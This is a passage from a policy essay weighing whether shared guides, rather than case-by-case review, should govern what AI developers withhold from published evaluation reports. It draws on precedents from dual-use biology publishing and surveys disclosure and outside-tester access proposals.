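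This is only one dispute, and the lack of a channel may not have led to a bad decision, since the majority could have been right that the revised papers were safe to publish. *Nature* concluded that in future it would neither redact key findings nor limit them to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, told a National Academies committee that a university couldn't be expected to keep such information confidential. He also said that six papers from 2015 and 2016 had needed a technical assessment of their risk, and that the journal had rejected none of them on those grounds.

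### Where guides win and where they don't

The clearest advantage of a guide over case-by-case decisions is consistency. In 2017, the National Academies examined how the United States handled sensitive biology and found that agencies and other organizations were still judging papers case by case, with "no agreed upon common standard or process". A guide would at least give reviewers the same starting point.

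The objection to a guide is that its drafters can't foresee every hazard. US policies of 2012 and 2014 covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 named pathogens and toxins. When NIH checked its own projects against the first policy, it found 785 that involved a listed pathogen or toxin but judged only 10 of them to be of real concern, so the list alone was far too broad.

The list was also too narrow. In 2001, scientists working on pest control accidentally found that changing the mousepox virus could defeat the vaccine in mice. That raised fears that someone could do the same with the related smallpox virus, but mousepox wasn't on the list. A 2005 paper modeled how botulinum toxin might spread through the milk supply. It involved no laboratory work, so a reviewer looking for dangerous experiments would have found none. Imperiale and Casadevall argue that the category of "dual use" research,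 meaning research that people could use for good or harm, never clearly defined which work needs extra scrutiny.

A guide can include a catch-all entry that sends anything unfamiliar to a specialist. Specialists would then still judge the newest hazards, which may also be the worst, case by case. But most of an AI evaluation report is familiar material, such as scores, graders, human comparisons and hours of effort, and a guide can settle once how to treat it. That would also leave specialists more time for the unfamiliar cases.

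#### Speed

The decision on the two bird flu papers took about six months. With a guide, people can have most of their arguments before anyone is waiting for a decision.

Tests change quickly, though, so a guide saves work only if enough of it stays current. Suppose that writing a guide takes 80 hours, reviewing a report without one takes 20, and a guide that covers everything cuts the review to 8. The guide then saves 12 hours per report and makes up for the time spent writing it by the seventh report. A company that publishes six reports a year would reach that point in 14 months.

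If new kinds of tests keep appearing, the guide might cover only three quarters of each report, and drafters might spend 5 hours on new entries for each one. The saving would then fall to 4 hours per report, and it would take 20 reports, or more than three years, to recover the time spent drafting the guide. If four such companies shared it, they would reach 20 reports in 10 months. But if agreeing on the wording tripled the drafting time to 240 hours, they would need 60 reports and two and a half years.

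These hours are invented, but they suggest that a single company should start with a short guide to the parts of a report that rarely change. A long guide to one kind of test could be out of date before it saved any time.

#### Reasons that someone can check

With a guide, a company has to give its reasons for withholding information before it knows the evaluation result. An outside expert can dispute a guide entry such as "Elicitation method: withheld, because users could copy the prompts" much more easily than "Redacted for public safety", written on the day of publication.

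However, a guide entry can make a weak reason look official. Suppose a company doesn't want competitors to learn how it trains a model for biology tests, and the drafter of its guide gives the reason as "laboratory hazard". Every later report can then cite that entry, and readers may be less suspicious of it than they would be of an unexplained deletion. The company might not notice the problem, because its later reviewers would be following the guide honestly.

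An outside reviewer could catch some of this by asking who else receives the detail. If the company gives the same training method to ordinary business customers under a confidentiality agreement, it probably doesn't consider the method dangerous. The reviewer would have to see the guide's full reasons, including any the company doesn't publish.

#### Reports that readers can compare

If several developers used one guide, readers could compare their reports knowing that a missing score meant the same thing in each. But readers would need to see the guide, and attackers could then see it too. If an entry withheld scores on one subtopic, anyone reading it could infer that the subtopic matters.

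How much a published guide would help an attacker depends on its wording. The US policies on biology research publicly listed the 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment they covered, so officials evidently thought that scientists' need to know the rules outweighed the risk of giving terrorists a hint. A guide for AI reports could reveal even less, since a category such as "scores by subtopic" names no subtopic. Reviewers could keep the more specific examples to themselves.

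Readers would then know the categories but not where each one ends. If one company treated a sentence as a harmless description of its threat model and another treated it as hazardous, only someone with access to the closed examples could tell which had followed the guide.

### Steps toward common guidance

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, called for Congress to appoint a coordinator who would collect reports of dangerous AI abilities and pass the important ones to agencies that could act on them. It borrowed the idea loosely from software security, where a person who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

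The coordinator would need everyone to describe abilities in the same terms. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that writes technical standards, should lead that work. They named the Frontier Model Forum or an organization such as the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University as alternatives. Many of the experts they interviewed complained, without being asked, that existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues expected vague definitions to lead companies afraid of liability to report too much and companies unsure of their legal protection to report too little.

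Their proposal concerned private reports to the government and didn't cover what companies could publish. The Forum's tiers, the STREAM checklist and the EU's Code of Practice, all from 2025, come closer to addressing publication. The Forum promised to keep refining its tiers and acknowledged in a footnote that people might still disagree with its categories. The EU's code is the most official of the three, but it doesn't list which details a public summary may contain.

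Other proposals deal with what outside testers can see. The AEF-1 standard of 2025 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. The EU Code requires "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues criticize the code for not explaining what that means in practice, and in January 2026 they proposed three access levels that they believe match its standards.

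| Level | What outside testers get | Matching standard in the EU Code | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers, with minimal information about how the company built it | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | A limited view inside the model, with substantial information | State of the art | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | A full view inside the model, with comprehensive information | More innovative processes | A step change, or a release that depends on the test results |

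The levels would make a good entry in a guide, though they weren't meant as rules for publication. A report could print "AL1" without helping an attacker, and readers would know that the testers had seen only the model's answers.

The classified cyber benchmarking that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could lead to an official U.S. guide, but the guide would probably cover only cyber abilities, and the public might never see it.

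A guide may need several issuers, because no candidate has all the knowledge it requires. Government specialists could specify when biological information becomes hazardous, much as US nuclear officials wrote indicators for Anthropic to identify worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. A standards body could turn a checklist like STREAM into entries on what every report must include. Each developer could then add entries about its own model.

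This arrangement still needs somebody to settle disputes over what an entry in the guide means. A government testing institute seems the best candidate, since it has no model to sell and can keep secrets. But if the institute relies on companies to volunteer their new models, it could lose access by ruling against one of them.
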